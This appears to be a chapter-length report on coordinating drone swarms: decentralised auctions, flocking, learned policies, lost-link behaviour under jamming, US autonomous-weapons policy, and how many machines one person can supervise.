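Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two methods that let units share out tasks by exchanging bids. In the simpler one, the consensus-based auction algorithm, a unit holds one task at a time. Each unit keeps a table of the highest bid it has heard for each task and who made it. Of the tasks where its own bid would win, it bids on the one on which it scores best. It then compares tables with its neighbours, replacing lower bids with higher ones and settling ties by a fixed rule. A unit that loses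 its task bids on another.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes a version in which robots send only the table rows that have changed. They also forward bids they hear from others, so a bid can reach the whole group even if its sender has a short-range radio.

In the example, both units start by bidding on A, unit 1 with 10 and unit 2 with 9. Unit 2 receives the higher bid, gives up A and bids 1 on B. Unit 1 does not contest that bid, and the auction ends with a total of 11. Unit 1's bid on A contained no information about how well it would have done on B.

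Other auctions avoid this by using prices. In one devised by Dimitri Bertsekas, the price of A rises as long as both units bid for it. Unit 1 switches to B once the price of A passes one point, because B is then the better choice. Unit 2 would keep bidding up to eight points, so it gets A, and the total is 18. However, this method may take many more rounds of bidding.

The second of Choi and colleagues' methods, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, lets each unit hold a list of tasks. First, each unit builds its list one task at a time, adding the task that raises its own total the most. Then the units compare tables, and a unit that has lost a task removes it, along with everything it added afterwards. For instance, a drone may have bid high on area C because it would pass C on the way back from A. If it loses A, it will no longer pass C, so its bid on C was too high. The units repeat both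 steps until the tables stop changing.

Choi and colleagues proved that the units end up with a plan in which no two of them hold the same task, and that this plan is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. The case where each unit does a single task shows why. The bidding always fills the highest-scoring pairing still available, which can block at most two pairings from the best plan, one with the same unit and one with the same task. Neither can score higher than the pairing that blocked it, so the best plan is worth at most twice as much. In the example, giving A to unit 1 for a score of 10 blocks two pairings that score 9 each. If those pairings scored 9.99 and unit 2 scored 0 on B, the auction would reach 10 out of a possible 19.98, just over half.

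The guarantee holds only if the scores have diminishing returns, meaning that a task never becomes more valuable because the unit has already taken on another. This rules out tasks that are only useful together, such as blocking both ends of a road. The scores must also be accurate, since a plan that achieves half the best total on a wrong map may be worth nothing. *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives a more refined guarantee for a related algorithm, 1/(1 + κ) of the best total, where κ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of a task's value can remain once another task has been assigned. At κ = 1 the guarantee is one half.

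Finally, the units need a network. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) sets out three conditions for reaching agreement within a known time: the links stay the same, every unit can reach every other directly or by relay, and all units update in step. The bundle algorithm then finishes in at most N × D rounds. N is the smaller of the number of tasks and the number of tasks the units can take on between them. D is the network's diameter, the number of hops between the two units furthest apart. A swarm in flight will often break the first condition because its links change as the drones move.

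In simulation, the algorithm usually does much better than half the optimum. Rodriguez (2026), in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, compared its plans with the best possible ones for four sizes of swarm. The median plan reached 81 to 84 per cent of the optimum, although the weakest ordinary results fell below 65 per cent. A new auction that Rodriguez proposes reached about 97 per cent and needed about one round fewer. An owner who accepts a decentralised auction may therefore give up only a few per cent of the plan's value, provided that the radio works as well as in the simulation.

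### Why fewer messages can mean slower agreement

The methods also differ in how much radio traffic they create. The table counts the messages that 100 units and any central planner receive in a round where every unit reports once. The last column assumes that units with six neighbours are arranged like the cells of a honeycomb.

| Arrangement | Messages received per round | Most received by one machine | Rounds for news to reach everyone |
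|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 200 (100 reports, 100 orders) | 100, at the centre | 1 |
| Every unit hears every other | 9,900 (100 × 99) | 99 | 1 |
| Each unit hears six neighbours | 600 (100 × 6) | 6 | About 10 |

Central planning needs the fewest messages in total, but half of them arrive at one machine. If the swarm grows to 1,000 units, the planner receives 1,000 reports a round, while a unit with six neighbours still receives six. Having every unit hear every other is unworkable at that size because it requires 999,000 receptions a round.

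Listening to only six neighbours reduces the number of messages per round, but a bid moves one hop per round, so it takes about ten rounds to cross the group. By then the units have received 6,000 messages, which saves less than half of the 9,900 messages and takes ten times as long. For the bundle algorithm with 100 tasks, the upper limit rises from 100 rounds to 1,000. *Monitoring Diameters of Causal Communication Graph with Spatio-Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore proposes software that checks during a mission whether the network's diameter has stayed small enough for the bidding to run efficiently.

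A group with too few links may never agree. *Optimum k-Nearest Neighbors for Heading Synchronization on a Swarm of UAVs* points out that the network has to contain a spanning tree, so that information from at least one unit can reach all the others. Linking each unit to its nearest neighbours doesn't ensure this. If 14 drones fly in two tight clusters of seven, each drone's six nearest neighbours are the rest of its own cluster, and no bid passes between the clusters.

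A designer can instead fix the communication links between drones in advance. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications*, simulates a surveillance swarm in which some drones hover at fixed points. Each of the others receives messages from exactly three assigned neighbours and steers towards a weighted average of their positions. Rastgoftar proves that the swarm reaches its formation in a limited time. The drones need very few messages, but the proof requires all three links to hold, and the swarm has to rearrange its links if it loses a drone.

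Skipping repeated messages reduces radio traffic with fewer drawbacks than cutting links. In the event-driven version of the bundle algorithm, units broadcast only when a table entry changes, and they reach the same allocation within the same limit on rounds. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) also focuses on when to send messages. However, repetition protects against lost messages, since two drones may set off for the same area if the radio drops the only broadcast of a new bid.

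### Flocking rules and the Budapest flights

*Starling-Behavior-Inspired Flocking Control of Fixed-Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm in Complex Environments* summarises the three rules that the computer scientist Craig Reynolds used to animate a flock in 1987. Separation keeps each unit from hitting its neighbours, cohesion keeps it near them, and alignment matches its velocity to theirs. A drone following these rules needs only the positions and velocities of nearby drones, which it can observe or receive by radio. It uses them to work out its own speed and direction several times a second.

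The flocking rules don't assign tasks to individual drones. In the two-area example, cohesion and alignment would take both units to the same area. A swarm that has to divide up work also needs an auction or a planner, and flocking then keeps the drones from colliding on the way.

Delay is the main cause of disruption in real flocks. A drone flying at 8 metres per second is 8 metres away from the position it reported one second ago. Drones that react to old positions overshoot, correct too late and start to oscillate. *Optimal flock formation induced by agent heterogeneity* (2025), a theoretical study, found that delays can make a flock of identical units unstable, and that giving the units different settings can sometimes restore stability.

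The best evidence on outdoor flocks comes from Vásárhelyi's group at Eötvös University in Budapest. According to the university's own account, *Safe Drone Traffic in Smart Cities of the Future*, the group flew the first autonomous flock of at least ten quadcopters in 2014. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues then flew 30 in a bounded area with obstacles, without a leader or a ground station giving orders (*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, 2018). They adapted the alignment rule to the drones' braking ability, so close neighbours had to fly at nearly the same velocity, while distant ones could differ by as much as they could correct before meeting.

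The drones made their own decisions, but a supercomputer had chosen the settings for their rules. It simulated 100 drones with a one-second radio delay and scored each group of settings on six measures, including collisions, speed and whether the flock stayed together. It multiplied the six scores, so failure on any one ruined the result. It then kept varying the better settings across 15,000 simulated flights of ten minutes each. With the winning settings, drones steered away from each other gently from long range rather than sharply close up, which the team hadn't expected. The drones still collided occasionally in simulation, so the team increased the spacing by hand before real flights. With these changes, Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew the 30 drones at 8 metres per second.

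Drones in a flock also have trouble telling a neighbour's deliberate turn from a wobble. If they respond strongly to their neighbours, a gust that hits one drone disturbs the whole flock. If they respond weakly, the flock flies steadily but is slow to turn when one drone finds an obstacle. In *Adaptive leadership overcomes persistence–responsivity trade-off in flocking*, Balázs, Vásárhelyi and Vicsek (2020) had each drone broadcast a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it was trying to change direction. Neighbours gave more weight to a drone with a high number, which made it a leader while it had something to react to. In simulation, flocks with this rule both held their course and turned quickly, and the researchers also used it to fly 52 real drones. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) reports a comparable balance without temporary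 leaders, just by tuning how strongly the drones respond to each other.

The group's largest test was of traffic, in which each drone has its own destination. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues had every drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination ten times a second. Each drone calculated which neighbours it would pass too closely and started with the most urgent conflict. It chose the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that would avoid the conflict without speeding up, and repeated this until no conflicts remained. Separate rules pushed drones apart or slowed them down if they still got too close.

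Balázs and colleagues flew 100 drones in a circle with a radius of 125 metres, on two levels 14 metres apart, at up to 6 metres per second, without a collision. In the 97 flight logs recovered, drones came within the 3-metre safety distance of each other a few times, and the closest pass was 1.5 metres. The team advises anyone repeating the test to leave more room. The drones' average speed towards their destinations was 3.57 metres per second, close to the 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings, which is a good reason to take the simulator's results seriously.

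The radio handled the message load easily. Each drone would have received only about 100 kilobytes a second even if it had heard all the others, and it mostly heard nearby drones because reception faded beyond about 80 metres. When drones send only short position reports, a swarm of 100 is still too small for the message load to matter much.

The figure of 5,000 drones comes only from simulation. The drones made progress nearly as fast as a group of 100, but there were about 270 times as many collisions, or roughly five times as many per drone. Any pass within the safety distance counted as a collision. More spacing would reduce collisions but slow traffic. The increase in collisions fits Vásárhelyi's later view that large numbers are harder for decentralised swarms than people assume.

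Central control is also hard to scale up when paths must be planned in flight rather than in advance, as in a drone show. When Balázs and colleagues wrote, the largest swarm they knew of with paths planned in real time by a central computer had 20 miniature drones, flying indoors under a motion-capture system.

The traffic test shows that 100 drones can share a small airspace without a controller, as long as they have good satellite positions, which a ground station corrected throughout the flight. It didn't test whether they can share out work, because the software picked their destinations at random and the drones never had to negotiate who should go where.

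### Policies learned centrally and run locally

A computer can also learn the units' behaviour instead of tuning rules that people have written. Each unit gets a policy, a program (often a neural network) that turns what the unit observes into an action. A training program runs the mission in simulation many thousands of times, scores the team's result and adjusts the policies to raise the average score. During training, it can use the whole simulated map and the position of every unit. During the real mission, the training program is no longer used, and each unit runs its own copy of the policy on what it senses and the messages it receives.

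*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs*, a survey by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), notes that researchers usually describe the problem as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. This means that several decision-makers each see part of a changing world and share one score.

The two-area example shows why it helps to train the units together. Assume that when both search the same area, only the better search counts. The units have learned the plan worth 11, with unit 1 on A and unit 2 on B. If only unit 1 switches, the total falls to 9, and if only unit 2 switches, it falls to 10. A unit learning by itself would therefore keep its original area. A central trainer can switch both at once and find the plan worth 18. To find the best plan when the scores change, the units must still observe or exchange enough information to determine which of them should leave an area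 to the other.

In *The American Way of Swarm*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Schuety and Will (2018) trained drones to defend a base in a computer wargame. The drones influenced each other through digital "pheromones", marks on a heat map that imitate the scent trails of insects. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most successful settings, improved the attackers and defenders in turn over 780,000 games. Against a standard attacker, the trained defenders cut average damage to the base by 78 to 82 per cent compared with the same swarm before training, when its settings were close to random. The thesis therefore doesn't show that the trained swarm would beat a central planner. Schuety and Will list field tests as future work.

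Learned policies often fail outside the simulator. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* reports that standard simulators miss some of the effects of gusts and vibration on very small drones, so a policy that was reliable in training may not fly properly. A 4.4-gram board for running neural networks also shortens the flight of a popular 27-gram research drone by about 22 per cent, from roughly 440 seconds to 340. Larger drones have more room for computing, but situations that never came up in training are still a concern, especially if an enemy is looking for them.

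The Budapest flocks show that central training with local execution can work outdoors. But they are a limited test of it, because the supercomputer adjusted only the settings in rules that people had written and could inspect.

### Switching methods during a mission

In simulation, Zhou and Hunt's controller switches from central to local control when its planner falls behind. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) use a large language model to choose between central, hierarchical and "holonic" control, based on the task, swarm size, link quality and risk of failures. In holonic control, drones form teams among themselves and the teams combine into larger ones. A human operator sets the mission and is told about each change.

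In one simulation, the swarm grew to at most 20 drones under central control, 58 under hierarchical control and 128 under holonic control. The switching swarm reached 126 and, unlike the holonic one, was connected from the start.

These limits follow almost entirely from assumptions about energy. Each drone starts with 700 units and uses 10 per step, plus an amount for communication. With N drones in the swarm, that amount is 5 × N under central control, 3 × √N under hierarchical control and 1 under holonic control. A holonic drone therefore uses 11 units per step and runs out after 64 steps. The simulation adds two drones per step, so the swarm levels off at 2 × 64 = 128, the reported limit. Adding four drones per step would have doubled the limit without any improvement in coordination. The minimum of 42 drones for holonic control to work is also an assumption rather than a finding.

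The simulation reasonably illustrates why a designer might want to switch, but it can't be used to determine the size at which to do it. It also ignores the overhead of switching, which Zhou and Hunt's method accounts for. Drones that leave central control mid-search must at least agree on which areas are taken, and if they are switching because the link is poor, they have to reach that agreement over the same link.

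## What happens when the link to the centre is lost

Central monitoring works only while messages get through. When they stop, a hybrid swarm becomes a decentralised one, and each unit falls back on its lost-link behaviour, which is what its designers programmed it to do when it loses contact with its controller. Links drop in peacetime too. *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity* (2026) treats dropouts as a normal feature of real deployments, because the radio links between drones weaken as they spread out to search more ground.

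### How links fail

Radio signals fade with distance. In open air, a drone that flies twice as far away receives a signal a quarter as strong. Hills and buildings block signals, and at long range so does the curvature of the Earth. When many machines transmit on the same frequencies, the channel becomes congested, and messages collide or have to wait. A jammer deliberately transmits noise that drowns out the controller's signal.

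The company that provides the link can also switch it off. SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine on 1 February 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this quickly reduced Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges but was unlikely to end the attacks. Russian forces had already begun using mesh networks to control long-range drones.

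A working link can also be so slow that it has the same effect as a lost one. The rescue drone, for example, drops its life ring after ten seconds unless the operator cancels. If congestion delays the picture by six seconds and the cancellation by another six, the drone drops the ring before the cancellation arrives.

### Why jamming in Ukraine encouraged onboard autonomy

According to Petraeus and Flanagan, Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that within minutes the enemy will jam the control links or spoof them with false signals that the receiver accepts as real. A drone that needs a pilot until the last second is then likely to fail close to its target. Ukraine and Russia have both responded with machines that switch to onboard programming when they lose the link, and continue until the pilot regains control or the mission ends. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's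 Drone Innovations* (2025) reports that electronic warfare made traditional systems inadequate and increased demand for new communications, navigation and autonomy.

Autonomy is only one answer to jamming. CFR's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* describes how Ukrainian forces also guide some attack drones through fibre-optic cables, which jammers don't affect. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, reports that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, partly because their radios hop between frequencies. He considers the video link more vulnerable, and most pilots of small attack drones can't steer without it. In the assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, Ukraine lost no machines to jamming, which Petraeus and Flanagan credit to careful planning and disciplined use of radio.

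The autonomy that jamming has produced is also still limited. CSIS finds that software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission when given only a goal. Most drones still crash or drift off course if they lose their link.

### What a cut-off unit can do

Suppose that the twelve drones watching the river lose contact with their commander. Each could do one of five things:

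| Behaviour | What the drone does | What it saves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back to its launch point | The drone, and anyone it might harm unsupervised | An unwatched bridge, and a collision on the way back |
| Hold | Circles where it is | Its place in the patrol, if contact soon returns | A flat battery, and being an easy target |
| Continue the task | Keeps watching, and attacks if its rules allow | The mission | Acting on orders that the commander has changed |
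| Continue only the harmless parts | Keeps taking pictures but doesn't fire | Information, and the option to attack later | A target that escapes, and pictures that arrive too late |
| Seek contact | Climbs, or flies to where it last had a signal | Supervision | Leaving its post and exposing itself |

Civilian drones usually return home when they lose the link. *A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022) found that this was the only contingency mode on the DJI drones flown by the emergency services it covered. Crews had to set the return altitude before every flight, since a drone that flies straight home too low may hit a hill or a crane. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) names the return function as the most common cause of "fly-aways", in which a drone flies out of its owner's control. That finding comes from a search of online discussions, so it is weak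 evidence of how often this happens. But interference can disturb a drone's compass as well as its link, and a drone with a faulty compass may set off in the wrong direction.

One jammer can send every drone in a swarm home at the same time, which creates a risk of collision. The design in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) therefore gives each drone its own altitude for the return flight, based on its identification number. The drones can then stay apart without communicating, provided that they know their altitude.

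If the link is lost, the aircraft modelled in *Stochastic High Fidelity Autonomous Fixed Wing Aircraft Flight Simulator* (2023) keeps following the last objectives it received until it lands or regains contact. This is simple and hard to disrupt, but those objectives may no longer be right.

Designers often combine several behaviours. In a rule from *DesCert* (2022), a project on certifying software, a drone expects a regular "heartbeat" message from its ground station. After three seconds without one, it flies to a preset rally point and circles while it tries to re-establish a connection that lasts five seconds. If it succeeds, it resumes the mission; otherwise it goes home. It also goes home after the third loss of contact, even if the link has recovered, because the link is no longer reliable.

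*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) bases a drone's response on how much has failed. The drone hovers during a temporary loss of communication and returns to base after a permanent one. If it also can't work out its position, it makes an emergency landing. As a last resort, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. The drone can't tell at first whether a loss of communication is temporary, so the designer has to choose how long it hovers before returning. A longer wait avoids abandoning missions because of brief fades but keeps the drone hovering in a place that may be dangerous.

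The centre has a similar problem, because it receives no signal from either a crashed drone or a cut-off one. The design with separate return altitudes removes a drone from the active list when its heartbeat stops for too long, so that others can take over its work. If a hill is blocking drone 9's signal but the drone is still patrolling, its neighbours may fly into its stretch of river. Predictable lost-link behaviour reduces this risk. If a silent drone returns at a known altitude, the centre can keep the others out of its way.

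A lost drone needs further rules to rejoin the swarm. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) represents the drone by all the zones it could have reached, given what it has observed since the fault. It then calculates rules that, whichever of those zones the drone is in, keep it out of unsafe states, bring it back to a known region and let it resume work with the others. The method assumes that only one drone is lost at a time, which is reasonable for a technical fault but not for jamming.

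### Stopping or carrying on

If a unit stops when it loses contact, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. Under the *DesCert* rule, three brief interruptions would end the mission, which is sensible for a civilian drone and could be disastrous for a military one. But a unit that carries on can't be recalled while the link is down. If the commander agrees to a ceasefire ten minutes after the jamming starts, the unit will go on attacking. It can't tell whether the commander has nothing to say or is trying to cancel the mission, because it receives nothing in either case.

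Some designs let the machine choose how to respond. In *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* (IEEE Spectrum), the manufacturer KrattWorks says its drone can either return home or fly on through the jamming until it recovers its satellite signal. This makes the drone's behaviour more flexible, but the commander can't be sure which it will do.

Continuing only the harmless parts of a task is a better compromise. If the river drones may keep watching but not fire, a jammer can stop them from attacking a rocket launcher but not from seeing it. The designer has to decide what counts as harmless. Taking photographs is usually harmless, but flying over a border to take them may not be.

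US policy used to require a version of this compromise. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive said that if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The updated directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), omits this provision. The practical change may be small, because the new text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose new targets when cut off would count as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials.

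The 2023 directive also requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't, it must stop or obtain further input from its operator, so during an outage it has to stop. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the area limit was new and concludes that the department can't field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and geography. However, the directive doesn't require weapons to stop just because the link has failed. It lists jamming among the causes of failure, but says that keeping the risk acceptable doesn't mean never attacking. The update that the White House ordered in June 2026 could change any of these rules.

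### Counting unmonitored decisions

During an outage, the centre cannot stop any of the decisions that units make. The number of these decisions is the number of units multiplied by the length of the outage and divided by the time between each unit's decisions. If 30 units each make one consequential decision every five minutes, they make 30 × 20 ÷ 5 = 120 in a 20-minute outage.

Limits that the commander sets beforehand reduce this exposure. Suppose that units may act for only five minutes after losing contact, that only ten of them are inside the area where they may act, and that half of the decisions concern acts they may perform alone:

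| Limits in force | Calculation | Unmonitored decisions in 20 minutes | In two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 units × 4 | 120 | 720 |
| Time | 30 units × 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Area | 10 units × 4 | 40 | 240 |
| Permitted acts | 30 units × 4 × ½ | 60 | 360 |
| All three | 10 units × 1 × ½ | 5 | 5 |

Only the time limit caps the total number of decisions, since the other two limits let decisions accumulate for as long as the outage lasts. A commander rarely knows how long that will be, so the time limit is the most important of the three. It also helps an enemy most, because the enemy only has to keep jamming until the time limit expires. With all three limits, the units leave 115 decisions unmade in 20 minutes, and some of those would have been right and urgent.

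If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is about 70 per cent over 120 decisions and 5 per cent over five. Mistakes in a swarm are often not independent, though, because the units tend to run the same software. If that software mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, all 30 units will make the same error. An operator who notices after five minutes can halt the swarm after about 30 decisions if the link is working, but during the outage the error can affect all 120. Monitoring therefore helps to stop a mistake from being repeated, even if the operator approves no individual decision.

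Limits have this effect only if the software treats them as absolute. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of up to 200 aircraft with limited radio range, delays, lost messages and zones without radio contact. Under firm rules, the software rejected any plan that needed more connections than the team had, and used a fallback if no permitted plan remained. But it weighed keeping a safe distance against other goals. In one comparison, a newer version of the controller succeeded in 70 per cent of simulated missions, up from 56 per cent, but the share with a collision rose from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Grosvenor and colleagues caution that their simplified jammers and random message losses don't make the communications realistic.

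When the link returns, the units can send a full record of all 120 decisions. The operator can use it to correct the software, investigate an attack or change the next order, but can't undo a strike. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich call this asynchronous supervision, and it is review rather than control. The 2023 directive makes a similar distinction by defining an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is impossible for an operator who hears about the damage 20 minutes later.

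### DARPA's trials with communications offline

In its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a swarm's ability to keep operating without contact with its commander. Previously, an aircraft that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission. CODE software was meant to let a group of aircraft keep pursuing the commander's objectives while adapting to threats and targets that appeared after they lost contact.

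DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave them objectives and supervised them at first. The testers then cut off communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft had to find and engage targets behind simulated air defences, including some that weren't in the original plan. DARPA reports that they shared information, divided up the objectives and kept to the intent of the mission plan without live human direction.

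In the final demonstration, at Yuma in February 2019, six real Tigershark drones flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. In four runs, the testers confronted them with virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. The drones achieved their objectives even without communications or satellite navigation, according to DARPA's *In the Sky and on the Ground* (2019).

These trials are good evidence that a group of aircraft can continue a shared task and adjust its plan without a working link to the centre, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it can do so. DARPA's accounts include no success rates, no count of wrong decisions and no comparison with aircraft that followed their last programmed mission. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft for which DARPA intended the software, and the enemy was virtual. The aircraft shared information, so they must have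 kept some contact with each other at least part of the time, though DARPA describes this communication as "minimal". The trials therefore tested the loss of the link to the centre more than the loss of all links.

### Errors that spread between units

Links between units let a swarm coordinate when it loses contact with the centre, but they can fail too. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review of research on mixed swarms, warns that losing one relay can split the group in two. It suggests using machines that fly high and stay up for a long time as relays. Training under simulated jamming may also help. In one study the review cites, policies trained this way had a mission success rate 40 per cent higher than traditional methods when the researchers jammed the swarm.

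A working link can still carry false information. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, studied simulated swarms in which each drone steers partly by the positions its neighbours report. They gave one drone a false satellite position, which it passed on to the others. In many missions, a neighbour changed course to stay in formation and hit an obstacle or another drone. The error could be small enough for a single drone to tolerate safely. The drone with the false position was not the one that crashed, which would make the cause hard to find. Encrypting the messages wouldn't have helped, because a genuine member of the swarm sent them.

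The same thing can happen without an enemy. In an auction, a drone whose faulty gauge shows a full battery may bid high for a distant area, win it and run out of power on the way. The other drones forward its bid like any other, so the whole group treats the area as taken. If the link were working, the centre might notice that the drone had been flying for an hour and couldn't have a full battery.

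Units can check some of this information themselves. Drone 8 could compare the position drone 9 reports with what its own camera shows, or ignore a neighbour whose reported position suddenly jumps. But the checks can't be too strict, because a drone that ignores correct reports from its neighbour may fly into it.

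## How many machines one person can monitor

A drone can catch some errors by comparing its neighbours' reports with its own sensor readings, but hybrid control relies on a person to notice the rest. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle to an acceptable standard. Published figures range from about one to more than a hundred, partly because "handling" covers very different jobs. For example, a person can order 100 drones to search a town without monitoring any of them.

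### The fan-out formula

In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed dividing a robot's activity time (AT), during which it works usefully after an instruction, by the interaction time (IT) that the user spends on it:

FO = AT / IT

A variant in Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, uses neglect time (NT), which is how long the user can ignore the robot before its performance becomes unacceptable:

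FO = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a drone can search alone for 160 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention. While it searches, the operator can attend to eight other drones for 20 seconds each, so the fan-out is (160 + 20) / 20 = 9. If each drone hovers idle while it receives instructions, only eight are working at any moment, and the activity-time formula gives 160 / 20 = 8. If a drone keeps working while it receives instructions, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers, its activity time is 180 seconds and both formulas give nine.

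A designer can raise fan-out by making the machines more independent or the instructions quicker to give, but a higher fan-out isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, and also makes the job take longer. A robot that accepts instructions written in formal logic might run for hours, but writing them could take so long that the user gains nothing.

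Interaction time also depends on how many robots there are. Olsen and Wood divide it into finding the robot that most needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and entering the command. Finding the right robot takes longer in a larger group, and so does remembering its situation if the robots are doing different things. If having nine drones raises the interaction time from 20 seconds to 30, fan-out falls to (160 + 30) / 30, or about six, and the operator can't keep up with all nine.

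### The supposed limit of eight robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula by having groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes, with cash prizes for the fastest. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were active on average. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, and people kept only 1.5 active. Robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles raised the average to 5.1, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. A smaller display that forced users to scroll cut the average from 5.1 to 4.0. When the researchers sped up the simplest robots, the average fell from 1.5 to 0.9.

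Most interaction happens in the user's head, so Olsen and Wood couldn't time it. They calculated the effort by dividing activity time by fan-out, so the formula fits each result automatically. They could still test whether the calculated effort stayed the same for different robots with the same controls. In the first races it was about the same for the three types, at 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9. In a later race, the effort per robot fell from 3.5 to 2.5 as the researchers sped up the robots and users managed fewer of them. This fits the idea that each robot takes more effort when there are others to watch.

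These experiments became associated with the number eight. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, write that Olsen and Wood found a plateau of about eight robots, beyond which more robots brought diminishing returns. But the plateau in Olsen and Wood's paper illustrates the concept, and the averages they measured range from 0.9 to 9.1. Eight is a reasonable figure for fairly capable robots that work separately and often need help, but it isn't a general limit on human attention.

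One person can steer hundreds of simulated robots when every robot receives the same command, as Becker and colleagues showed with an online game. Players used the arrow keys to steer up to 500 robots, and steering 500 took no more key presses than steering five. Players who had to push an object through a maze were fastest with about 130 robots, perhaps because of the relative sizes of the robots, the object and the obstacles.

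### One commander and 100 robots

OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities, tested group commands with real machines. The commander chooses a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software turns it into instructions for individual machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles at the final exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

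A second team at the same exercise measured the strain on its commanders. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two people who took turns directing a swarm of small drones and ground robots. Both had worked on the project for four years and helped develop the system. The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a 3D model of the town, loaded a prepared plan, and then ordered further tactics as information came in. The software could choose suitable vehicles near the target, and the vehicles planned their own routes.

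Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that threshold, which amounts to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours of measurements. The longest spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Overload made up 3.1 per cent of the estimates, although the paper gives 3.2, apparently from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

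Problems seem to have caused more overload than the number of vehicles did. The longest period of overload came when the radio network kept failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. On a day when visitors were watching, the commander tried to keep as many machines as possible moving, and 16 per cent of the workload estimates during the 35-minute demonstration were in overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. Both commanders said that their workload rose when they had to pick vehicles one at a time. One commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

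Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that an expert can command about 100 vehicles in this way without being overloaded for long. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles from a pool of 91 real and 30 simulated ones. Other people changed the batteries, watched for danger and passed on requests. The commanders couldn't wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone. This is a serious gap, because they expected vision to be one of the main demands of the job.

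The study also measured how hard the commanders worked but not how many problems they missed. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the vehicles identified each tag by looking it up in a table. The commanders therefore didn't have to judge whether a drone had mistaken a farmer for a soldier, the kind of error a human monitor is supposed to catch.

### Why group commands don't make checking faster

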